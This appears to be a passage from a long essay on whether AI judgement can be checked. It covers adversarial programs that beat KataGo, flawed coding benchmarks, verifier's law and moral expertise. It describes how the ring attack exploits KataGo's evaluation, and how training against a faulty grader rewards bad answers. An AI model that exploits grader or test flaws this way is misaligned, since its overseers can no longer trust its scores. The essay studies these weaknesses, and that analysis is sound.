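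The first attacker used only 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The attacker secured one corner and left some stones scattered in the area KataGo controlled. Human players would normally treat such stones as dead and remove them before counting, but the Tromp-Taylor rules leave them on the board, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them once both sides had passed.

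According to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, some Go players dismissed this attack because it seemed to rely on quirks of one set of rules. People agree on who won only if they have agreed on the rules. KataGo's training and settings used Tromp-Taylor scoring, so the losses were real, though not very interesting. When the team stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

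The team then trained a second attacker against the patched program, with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when it ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which the team estimates it is much stronger than the best human players. It still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

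The attacker is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, shows Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beating it convincingly. The test was a little unfair to the attacker, because the attacker predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. So a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No set of Elo ratings can represent these results. The attacker's score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, and the novice would have to be rated higher still.

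People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the attacker beat that version in 47 per cent of games, even when KataGo used 4,096 simulations.

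Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. In the other, they trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the older type uses a local method to judge whether a group of stones will survive, and that this method fails on large groups.

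| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers in the table all use some form of the ring trick. Another attacker used a different method to beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations. That method starts with KataGo giving away two stones for no reason.

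The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, reports that the 65 per cent win rate in the first row fell to 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. A separate attacker that Tseng's team trained against the nine-round version won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

The result for the vision transformer suggests that the older type of network isn't the only cause. The team suspects self-play. A program that plays only against its own style may almost never see a large ring under attack, so its training wouldn't correct mistakes in how it evaluates one.

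The attacks show that beating one fixed opponent is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. They don't show that the win signal was wrong, since the attackers did win. Results are a good test of general playing strength only when the opponents are varied, and preferably when some are looking for weaknesses.

KataGo beats the best humans when they play normally, but a human who knows the right trick can beat it, which makes "superhuman" less clear. Adam Gleave, who led the research on this weakness, prefers "typically superhuman", according to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* David Wu, who created KataGo, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

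The win signal also made it possible to find KataGo's flaw. The attackers learned from game results, and their victories convinced people who had believed KataGo was unbeatable that it could lose.

### Proofs, software tests and grading by models

Other fields have tests that share some of these properties.

| Property | Formal proof | Unit tests | Model grading by a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the judgement in training | Yes | Mostly | No |
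| Verdict on unfamiliar answers | Yes | Yes, but only on what the tests cover | Yes, but less reliable |
| Cheap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undisputed | Yes, for the formal statement | Not always | Often not |
| Hard to pass without the skill | Yes | Only if the tests are thorough | Not reliably |
| Same as the goal | Partly | Partly | Depends on the rubric |

Formal proofs come closest to games. A mathematician or a program writes the proof in a special language, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step follows from the axioms. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then produced 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

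Proof checking still differs from games. Someone has to translate an ordinary mathematical question into the formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A failed attempt may also provide little information, because it doesn't show that the statement is false. And the checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving.

Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. For each one, a model has to fix a bug without seeing the tests, and its solution counts only if every test passes.

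OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details of one solution, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't include. Because the audit covered only these 138 problems, the 59.4 per cent rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty problems alone make up about 16 per cent of its 500 problems.

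Models could also pass the tests without the skill they were meant to measure. Every leading model in the audit could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, presumably because they were in its training data. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the tests check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks. Meanwhile, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and it is hard to tell how much of that was real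 improvement.

Most writing can't be checked with a proof checker or unit tests, but a model can grade it against a rubric, a list of criteria. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with checklists showing that several models have confirmed, for example, that the factual claims are accurate and the central idea is new. This would be much cheaper than human checking. The software researcher Martin Monperrus notes that a model can now write a paper in minutes while reviewers need hours to assess it, and advises people to "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker".

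A rubric can make grading more consistent, and some criteria, such as whether an answer includes a particular date, require little judgement. But on questions like whether an argument is convincing, the grader relies on learned judgement, much like that of KataGo's value network. That network was good enough for superhuman play, yet it estimated a 99 per cent chance of winning in positions where KataGo was about to lose.

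Training against such a grader also makes its mistakes more important. Suppose a grader passes 90 per cent of good answers and 5 per cent of bad ones. If 20 per cent of a model's answers are good, 82 per cent of those that pass will be good, so the grader is useful for sorting them. But if the grader always passes one kind of bad answer and the model trains on its verdicts, that kind earns an average reward of 1 while good answers earn 0.9, so training will push the model towards the bad answers. This is close to what happened to KataGo, except that the attacker's reward depended on the rules of Go rather than on KataGo's own evaluations.

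### Does progress in AI follow verifiability?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) proposes verifier's law, which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: everybody agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results correlate closely with quality, and the results can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

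Games don't fully meet the last two conditions, because a single result is noisy and shows only who won. But averaging many results gives a continuous score, as Wei points out for other pass-or-fail tests. He also notes that preparation, such as writing an answer key, can make a task easier to verify. Other tasks are harder to check than to attempt. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

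Wei predicts that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets his five conditions. He expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to verify than at others. Silver and Sutton make the related argument that training on human ratings usually limits how good a system can get, because it can't discover a strategy that the raters undervalue. They want rewards to come from the consequences of an action, such as a person's sleep and heart rate after they take health advice.

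The evidence for verifier's law is weaker than it looks. Wei points out that AI has already solved most of the tests researchers have proposed for it, and that most of those tests are easy to verify. But he also says that tests that are hard to verify would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore leaves out most of the tasks on which the law predicts slow progress, as well as progress that nobody can measure well.

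Easy verification isn't enough either. A computer can easily check the factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but for a well-chosen number nobody knows a practical way to find them with ordinary computers. A program that guesses learns almost nothing from a wrong guess, because it gets no sign of how close it was. Wei's condition about ranking solutions partly covers this case, and his law applies only to tasks that are "possible to solve". But excluding every easily checked task that AI fails to solve would make the law hard to test.

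Language models are a better objection, because they write passable essays and give useful advice though neither task has a reliable verifier. Silver and Sutton accept this and claim only that imitation is unlikely to produce superhuman ability on many important tasks. The results from chess and Go fit this narrower claim better than Wei's law, since programs that copied people became competent but stayed near the level of the players they copied.

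Training may also carry over from one task to another. *Rethinking verifiability*, a blog post, distinguishes problems whose solutions anyone can check directly from problems that resemble ones with known answers. A model that trains on the problems with known answers may get better at similar questions that nobody can check. How far training carries over is uncertain. For instance, the chess network that trained only on puzzles got worse at chess as a whole.

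Silver and Sutton acknowledge that programs trained on games did not carry over to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards. They propose letting a user's goals and feedback determine which signals to combine into a reward. A signal such as heart rate can be measured objectively, but choosing to reward a low one is a matter of opinion, and so is deciding how much sleep is worth giving up for a career.

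Wei's first condition raises a similar problem, because it requires agreement but not independence. Silver and Sutton imagine a model that learned to reason about physics from human thought a thousand years ago and came to explain events in theistic terms. People of the time might well have agreed with its answers, so the answers could have met Wei's first condition. Experiments eventually exposed the mistakes in physics, which agreement would not have done.

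## Whether moral judgement has an independent check

An independent check would do for ethics what experiments do for physics. It would show whether a moral judge is right without relying on the same kind of judgement. People who doubt that ethics has such a check may be making any of three claims:

1. There are no moral truths, so a judgement has nothing to get right.
2. There are moral truths, but people can't find out what they are.
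3. People can find them out, but only by using the moral judgement that needs checking.

*Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* divides doubts about moral expertise in a similar way. Some philosophers think there is nothing to know in ethics, some think nobody is better placed than anyone else to know what is right, and others think experts may exist but ordinary people can't identify them.

The comparison with chess and Go assumes only that we have no way to check moral judgements except against other moral judgements. In a version of Go whose games never finished, experienced players would still prefer some moves to others, and some of their preferences might be correct, in that those moves would have won if anybody had counted the board. But the players couldn't show which preferences were correct, and a program that learned from them would have nothing else to learn from.

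### Realists, constructivists and anti-realists

*Moral Skepticism* (2014) gives some familiar reasons for doubt. People often have no argument for a moral view except an intuition that others don't share, and their views tend to follow their interests, culture or biology. These observations would be just as likely if moral truths existed but nothing corrected people's mistakes about them. People disagreed about the causes of disease for centuries, even though diseases had causes. So the observations more directly support the claim that moral judgement lacks a check than the claim that there are no moral truths.

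Moral realists believe that moral claims report facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, a superhuman judge is one who gets more of those facts right than people do. Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, describes human judgement on this view as a compressed copy of the moral facts, with some information lost. A machine could then in principle recover the lost information.

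A realist can accept that some moral truths are out of reach. On one theory of vagueness, a word like "permissible" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. If abortion lies near that boundary, there is a fact about whether it is permissible, but no person or machine is better placed than any other to discover it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* objects that this can't apply to every moral claim, because "torturing babies for fun is permissible" is nowhere near the boundary.

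Constructivists think moral claims are true or false because of what follows from people's practical commitments. If those commitments differ from person to person, a superhuman adviser would work out yours better than you can. Some constructivists look for commitments that everyone shares. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that acting at all commits a person to Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids, among other things, using people merely as means.

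If Korsgaard is right, ethics might be partly like mathematics. Somebody could write down the commitments that acting involves, derive a verdict from them and have a program check each step. The program couldn't check whether acting does involve those commitments, though, and most of the dispute about Korsgaard's view is about that. Constructivism therefore offers a partial test, but only to people who already accept its starting points.

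Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of the realist's kind. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and so is neither true nor false. Error theorists think that it tries to state a fact, but that all such statements are false because there are no objective values. An emotivist could call a system superhuman if its attitudes were better informed and more consistent than any person's, or if it predicted people's attitudes unusually well. An error theorist might value a system that was good at finding rules people could live by. Some of these abilities are easy to test. For example, a survey can show whether a system has predicted people's attitudes correctly, but doing this better than any person would make it superhuman at psychology rather than at moral judgement.

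Even if moral realism is true, ethics may not have the kind of check that winning provides in a game. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the realism of the philosopher Timothy Williamson, grants that there are moral truths but argues that the question of how to act remains. In chess, by contrast, a good move for somebody trying to win simply is one that makes winning more likely, according to Sparks in *Machines and Moral Judgment*. With any similar definition of a good action, such as one that satisfies the most preferences, people can still sensibly ask whether an action that fits the definition is good.

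### Telling who the experts are

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), the philosopher Sarah McGrath starts from an ordinary observation. If a geography expert tells you that Tartu is in Estonia, you can simply believe it. If somebody you regard as a moral expert tells you that eating meat is permissible, and you believe it for no other reason, something seems to have gone wrong. The argument has three premises:

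1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, there is nothing suspicious about taking their word.
3. Taking somebody's word on a moral question does seem suspicious.

It would follow that moral realism is false. McGrath favours one response to the puzzle but mainly wants to show how hard it is.

The puzzle applies only to what she calls pure moral deference. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives the example of John, who wants to donate to the charity that saves the most lives per dollar, and Stephanie, who works in the field and tells him which one it is. Later, John worries that he will mark a disruptive student too harshly, so he asks Stephanie to suggest a grade. Neither case is odd, because Stephanie knows more facts in the first and is less biased in the second. But if John slapped a colleague at a seminar and his only defence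 was that Stephanie had told him it was permissible, that would be pure deference, and it would sound absurd.

A realist could explain the difference by the lack of an independent check. People can check a weather forecaster's record without knowing any meteorology, because they can see whether it rained. A moral adviser's record contains only verdicts, and people can't mark them right or wrong without judging the cases themselves. So there may be moral experts whom nobody can reasonably defer to on contested questions, because nobody can identify them. In that case, the false premise is that experts deserve to be believed.

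This explanation may prove too much, because if trusting somebody requires a record checked in this way, people can't trust their own moral judgement either, since they have no such record for themselves. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation, that people find moral deference suspicious because they would be deferring to somebody no better placed to judge than they are. On that account, the suspicion should disappear if one judge really were better placed, but people would still need a way to find out that she was.

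Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, returns to a subject on which he had raised the credentials problem in 2007. It can be put like this:

1. People look for a moral expert when they can't answer a hard moral question themselves.
2. To recognise an expert, they would have to tell whether her answers to such questions are correct.
3. Anybody who could tell that wouldn't need the expert.

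The credentials problem is that the people who need moral experts can't recognise them. The same argument would rule out recognising expert doctors and chess players. But a beginner who can't assess a grandmaster's moves can still see who wins, and *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* notes that people can check the claims of experts in other fields against evidence. The argument therefore works for ethics only if ethics has nothing like a game result or a patient's recovery. The credentials problem adds little to the point that ethics lacks a check, but it does show that this lack harms anyone who needs advice.

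Dien Ho, whom Cholbi discusses, argues that disagreement between moral theories needn't rule out moral experts. Physicists haven't reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity, and nobody concludes that there are no expert physicists. Cholbi replies that rival physicists usually agree on the observations. In ethics, the counterpart of an observation is a judgement about a particular case, and people consult a moral expert precisely when those judgements are in dispute.

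McGrath's later work is more optimistic. Phillips (2020), reviewing her book *Moral Knowledge*, quotes its working hypothesis that people can gain moral knowledge in any of the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge. That is compatible with the lack of an independent check, because a person may know something without being able to prove to anyone else that she is the one who knows it.

### Calibrating intuitions

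When Galileo saw mountains on the moon through a telescope, his opponents could ask whether the instrument had produced them. The answer was to calibrate the telescope, by pointing it at objects of known size and shape to find out what distortions it introduced. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) asks whether anybody can calibrate philosophical intuitions, the immediate judgements that philosophers make about cases. He is criticising reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. He grants that this has the same form as scientific reasoning, where theory and data correct each other, but a scientist's confidence in a theory depends partly on confidence in the observations.

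Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* (2024), sets out Cummins's conditions in detail. The argument comes to this:

1. A source of evidence deserves trust only if somebody can calibrate it.
2. Calibrating intuitions requires an answer key for the same subject. The key can't come from intuitions, from anything else that needs calibrating, or from cases on which everyone already agrees.
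3. Only a fully worked-out theory of the subject could supply that key.
4. Anybody who had such a theory would no longer need intuitions.

Cummins concludes that intuition is "epistemologically useless, since it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

The last step leaves out answer keys that cover only part of a subject. A chess tablebase gives the correct result for positions with up to seven pieces, so a grandmaster's opinion of them is unnecessary. But we can also use it to check how often the grandmaster is right about those positions, which is some evidence of how reliable he is in positions with nine. The philosopher Jonathan Weinberg and his colleagues call a method of this kind extrapolative calibration. They doubt that any existing way of applying it to intuitions works, while Irikefe thinks some do.

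Galileo's telescope needed the same kind of extrapolation. According to Edouard Machery, whom Irikefe quotes, people tested it on objects such as towers, so critics could still argue that it might behave differently when pointed at the sky. Likewise, an answer key for part of a subject is useful only if the judge works in much the same way on the rest.

Irikefe's main reply is that eyesight would also fail Cummins's test. An optician checks your vision with a chart, but she reads the chart with her own eyes. If somebody has tested hers, that person used eyes too, and somewhere in the chain there is a pair that nobody has tested. Other senses would need testing too. But nobody concludes that eyesight is useless. Some philosophers model moral knowledge on perception. *Epistemology Moral* (2014) describes their view that people have a moral sense, which lets them see that causing pain is bad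 much as they see that something is red.

This shows that Cummins asked for too much. A check can be useful even if it depends on some perception, as the result of a Go game depends on a person or program reading the board correctly. But it has to be able to give a different answer from the judgement it is checking, and it must not share that judgement's mistakes.

Suppose your sight and your touch are each wrong 10 per cent of the time about things like whether a stick in water is bent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. When they agree, they are right 81 times out of 82, or about 99 per cent of the time. But if your touch always made the same mistakes as your sight, they would always agree and still be right only 90 per cent of the time.

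People can check whether a stick that looks bent in water really is bent by measuring it or taking it out. Irikefe considers this objection and replies that measuring instruments presuppose reliable senses too. That's true, but the refraction that misleads the eye doesn't cause the same error in the ruler's measurement. There are fewer independent sources to check a moral judgement against. Two people may make the same moral mistake because they grew up with the same assumptions.

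The comparison with colour could also support imitation. Some philosophers think a thing is red simply because it looks red to normal people in good conditions. If wrongness worked the same way, no moral judgement could be better than an accurate prediction of what those people would judge in good conditions, and superhuman ethics would make little sense. But most realists think a whole society can be wrong about slavery, so they can't treat its verdicts as the standard.

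### Facts, biases and clear cases

Ethics has some partial answer keys, and facts are the best of them. If John gives to a charity because he believes that it saves the most lives per dollar, researchers can check whether it does. Many moral disagreements are at least partly about facts like this, and a system that knew more of them would often give better advice than people do. This check meets most of the six conditions that make winning at chess or Go a reliable test, but only for the factual part of the question. It can't show whether John ought to prefer saving the most lives to helping people in his own town.

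John can also check for bias by marking the disruptive student's paper with the name covered and seeing whether the grade changes. If the paper gets a C with the name showing and a B with it covered, his dislike probably affected the grade. The test relies on the judgement that a student's behaviour in class shouldn't affect the mark for a paper, but John already accepts that, so he can use it to correct himself.

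Inconsistency can reveal a mistake in moral judgement. If somebody approves of an action when it is described as saving lives, but condemns it when it is described as preventing the same deaths, the two verdicts can't both be right. The conflict doesn't show which one is wrong. Consistency doesn't show that verdicts are right either, since a judge who approved of everything would never be inconsistent in this way.

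Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* discusses psychological evidence that irrelevant factors distort ordinary people's moral intuitions. One defence is that philosophers' training makes their intuitions more reliable, as a physicist's training does in physics. Experiments show that physicists' training works, but defenders of the analogy still have to show that philosophers' training does.

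Lohmar (2021) argues in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* that moral philosophers are more reliable on moral questions than the average person. The argument doesn't use an independent check. Suppose you have to decide how much to give to charity. You find out the facts, look for biases, think about similar cases and discuss the question with others. Afterwards, you can often see what was wrong with your first reaction, perhaps that you had too little information or overlooked something important. So your later self is a better judge of this question than your earlier self. Moral philosophers do more of this than most people for moral questions generally, and they also have training in logic, concepts and moral theories.

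The argument is persuasive for the mistakes it lists, because people can recognise each kind once somebody points it out. It is weaker for mistakes that nobody involved recognises. A group of philosophers could spend years refining a view that rests on a shared prejudice and later think they had made progress. Lohmar points out that being better than average isn't enough. If the average person were wrong about 70 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions, somebody wrong about 55 per cent would be a better judge but still do worse than chance. He thinks this is unlikely, since people surely do better than chance. That seems right, but the main evidence for it is that people's verdicts on clear cases look correct to other people.

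Clear cases are useful mainly for finding bad judges. An adviser who sees nothing wrong with torture for fun has failed, and nobody needs a theory of ethics to know it. But passing is only weak evidence of moral expertise. Cholbi argues that nearly everybody knows there is something wrong with lying, injuring people and breaking promises, so a moral expert has to know a good deal more than that.

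People's judgements about clear and hard cases are somewhat connected. Irikefe describes research by Guy Kahane and colleagues, who asked people about dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. Participants who favoured such sacrifices tended to be more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000. The correlation was 0.25, so answers to one kind of question account for about 6 per cent of the variation in answers to the other. Irikefe uses this to show that answers to philosophical cases are connected with everyday morality. The correlation doesn't show whether pushing the stranger is wrong, because people who are lax about expenses may still be right about trolleys.

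### What Delphi's accuracy measures

Delphi is the closest moral counterpart to Maia. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang et al., 2021) describes this language model, which was trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations, mostly from existing collections written and labelled by online workers. Delphi gives a verdict on any action a user types in, for example that helping a friend is good. It also learned to change the verdict when the details change, so helping a friend spread fake news is bad.

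Jiang's team asked people to check Delphi's answers and reported an accuracy of up to 92.1 per cent, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model without the moral training. These figures aren't comparable with Maia-3's 57.1 per cent accuracy at predicting human chess moves, because the answer to a moral question with a few possible verdicts is easier to predict than a chess move, especially if most people agree on the answer.

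Delphi's accuracy measures how often people who were asked to check its answers accepted them. This is an achievement, since the model had to apply what it learned to situations it had not seen. But suppose that every question has a correct yes-or-no answer and that the people who label the test give it 85 per cent of the time. A perfect moral judge would score 85 per cent. A model that imitated the labellers could score 92 per cent, even though some of its answers would be wrong.

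The copy's score also does not show how good the copy is. It scores 92 per cent because it disagrees with the labels on 8 per cent of the questions. If it is right on all of those, it answers 93 per cent of all the questions correctly, and if it is wrong on all of them, it answers 77 per cent correctly. To find out which is the case, somebody would need better labels, as the Maia team needed Stockfish to tell which human moves were blunders.

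Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, which predicts what people judge to be right. They also report biases and inconsistencies in its answers. After they put it online, users found failures, including advice that one should commit genocide if it made everybody happy. People knew at once that this was wrong, so checking Delphi against clear cases worked here, but it would not have revealed a mistake that Delphi shared with its users.

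LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. A benchmark is a dataset together with a way of scoring answers against it. Their main argument has four steps:

1. A benchmark for ethics needs correct answers to compare a system's answers with.
2. There are correct answers only if there are moral facts, and researchers can use them only if they have access to those facts.
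3. Philosophers dispute whether there are moral facts, so researchers can't take them for granted.
4. Without moral facts, a benchmark measures something else, such as agreement with the people who supplied the answers.

The main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old. The results describe what players said they preferred, and a car could match the average player's preferences without behaving as it ought to. Some of the researchers behind the game later used its data to propose a voting system for ethical decisions, which treats those preferences as settling what a car ought to do.

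LaCroix and Luccioni add that philosophers design moral dilemmas to bring out conflicts between principles, so the dilemmas have no agreed right answer, and people who use them as test questions misunderstand their purpose. And no dataset can cover every unusual situation a system will meet in the world, where a mistake could do much more harm than losing a game of chess.

The steps don't support a conclusion as strong as "impossible". If the existence of moral facts is in dispute, so is whether a benchmark could measure them. A high score therefore gives a company no grounds for calling its system ethical, which is the claim that worries LaCroix and Luccioni most. Tests of driving and medical diagnosis also miss unusual situations, but they are still useful. A test made up of clear cases could at least show that a system is bad.

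LaCroix and Luccioni compare moral judgement with image recognition, citing research that found labelling errors in an average of 3.3 per cent of the examples in some widely used datasets. Researchers could find those errors because anybody could look at a picture again and see that its label was wrong. Looking again at a moral question only produces another moral judgement. LaCroix and Luccioni propose measuring whether a system fits certain values and stating openly whose values they are. Such a test would be possible, but it would measure how well the system imitates the people who hold those values.

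### What could vindicate a surprising verdict

On 10 March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Professionals would normally have played closer to the edge, and commentators thought the move might be a mistake. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, so a program that only copied people would almost never have played it. AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match 4–1.

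A single win is weak evidence that any one move was good, though AlphaGo's win is often treated as proof. Suppose a sceptical professional gave the move a 25 per cent chance of being good, and that AlphaGo would win 80 per cent of games after a good move there and 70 per cent after a poor one. The win should then raise the professional's estimate only to about 28 per cent.

Strong programs could settle the question by playing 400 games from the position after move 37. With these figures, AlphaGo's side would win about 320 of them if the move was good and about 280 if it was poor, with a standard deviation of about 9. The professional could compare the result with 400 games after the move he would have chosen, without understanding why move 37 works. The test is fair to his side, because it could show that the commentators were right.

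Suppose a system agrees with thoughtful people on nearly every moral question but judges that keeping pets is wrong. Most people find this silly, and a model of human judgement would give it a very low probability, just as AlphaGo estimated that a human was very unlikely to play move 37.

People could ask the system for its reasons and check some of them. It might cite evidence that dogs suffer when their owners leave them alone all day, and researchers could find out whether they do. It might point out that most people think it wrong to cage a wild animal for company. People would then have to find a relevant difference between the two cases or change their minds about one of them. Either reason might rightly persuade many people.

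But suppose that the facts turn out as the system said and people still disagree. They know how much the dogs suffer and how much their owners enjoy the company, but they disagree about how to weigh one against the other. No test like a 400-game match would settle that. The system may have noticed something about animals that people have missed, or its training may have left it with an error that only shows up in cases like this one. It would give the same verdict either way, and its confidence wouldn't show which is true, since that could be as misplaced as KataGo's.

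People can therefore confirm a surprising moral verdict only as far as its reasons lead back to something they can check or already accept. Reasoning of this kind might still take a system well beyond what any one person has thought of, since nobody knows all the relevant facts or notices every inconsistency. People couldn't confirm verdicts that depend on a moral consideration whose existence or proper weight they don't already recognise, and these verdicts are the closest counterparts to move 37.

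### Learning from a better player and preferring better-sounding advice

Chess players can learn from a program that is better than they are. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people didn't already have. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were not typical of human play.

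They then tested four top grandmasters. The players first looked for the best move in positions that each illustrated one of these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same ideas. All four did better on the final positions than on the first ones. The sample was very small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the study suggests that people can learn some chess ideas from a superhuman program.

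The study scored the grandmasters by comparing their moves with AlphaZero's. That comparison alone would show only that they had come to agree with the program. Their agreement counts as learning because AlphaZero's results had already shown that it was the better player, and the grandmasters could test the ideas further in games.

The nearest experiment on moral advice relied on people's opinions of which advice was better. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*. American participants read both sets of advice on dilemmas that readers had sent in and, on average, rated GPT-4o's as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

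The word "perceived" in the title is accurate, because the ratings measure how persuasive the advice was to people who read it. The ratings would be the same whether GPT-4o gave better moral advice than Appiah or slightly worse advice in a warmer tone. The participants were also in the position Cholbi describes, since people who could reliably tell which answer to a hard dilemma was correct would have little need for either adviser.

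If Lohmar is right about philosophers, asking them instead of the public would improve the ratings, but the ratings still wouldn't be a check like a game result. Suppose four leading ethicists studied GPT-4o's verdicts as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves, and afterwards agreed with it more often on new cases. They might have learned something about ethics, or they might have been persuaded to share GPT-4o's mistakes. The grandmasters could find out which had happened to them by playing chess, but the ethicists would have no equivalent test.

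## Coherence, agreement and debate as tests of moral judgement

Even if people can check moral judgements only against other moral judgements, some ways of checking may be much better than others. They can check whether one judge's verdicts fit together (coherence), whether separate judges reach the same verdict (agreement), or which side wins an argument in front of a judge (debate). They can also define the right verdict as the one a fully informed and impartial person would reach (idealised judgement). The table shows how each of these scores on the six properties that make winning a reliable test.

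| Property | Coherence | Agreement | Debate | Idealised judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the judgement in training | Partly | Only if the judges' mistakes are unrelated | No | Yes, by definition |
| Verdict on unfamiliar answers | Only when answers conflict | Only when judges agree | Yes | None that anyone can obtain |
| Cheap | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a model as judge | No |
| Undisputed | Only for plain contradictions | No | No | No |
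| Hard to pass without the skill | No | No | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Same as the goal | No | No | No | Yes, if the theory is right |

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers who test moral views for coherence usually follow a method that John Rawls described in 1971. You begin with your considered judgements, the ones you make when you are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. You then look for principles that explain them, and wherever a principle conflicts with a judgement, you revise one or the other. When everything fits, you have reached reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

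Suppose you think lying is always wrong, but also that someone hiding a refugee may lie to police who come looking. You might amend the principle to allow lies that protect innocent people. But the amended principle seems to allow a doctor to lie to a patient to spare him distress, which you think is wrong. So you amend it again, or decide that the doctor did nothing wrong.

Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred a wide version of the method, in which you also consider rival principles, the arguments about them and relevant theories from other subjects, such as psychology. Daniels added a rule against circular support. Suppose you believe that nobody should be very badly off, adopt a principle that requires this, and defend the principle with a theory that nobody is responsible for their choices. If you believe the theory only because it implies that nobody should be very badly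 off, it gives the principle no extra support. Daniels's rule requires the theory to rest on judgements other than the ones the principle was meant to explain.

This makes wide reflective equilibrium a little like checking sight against touch. But the separate judgements still come from one person, who may make the same mistake in several of them.

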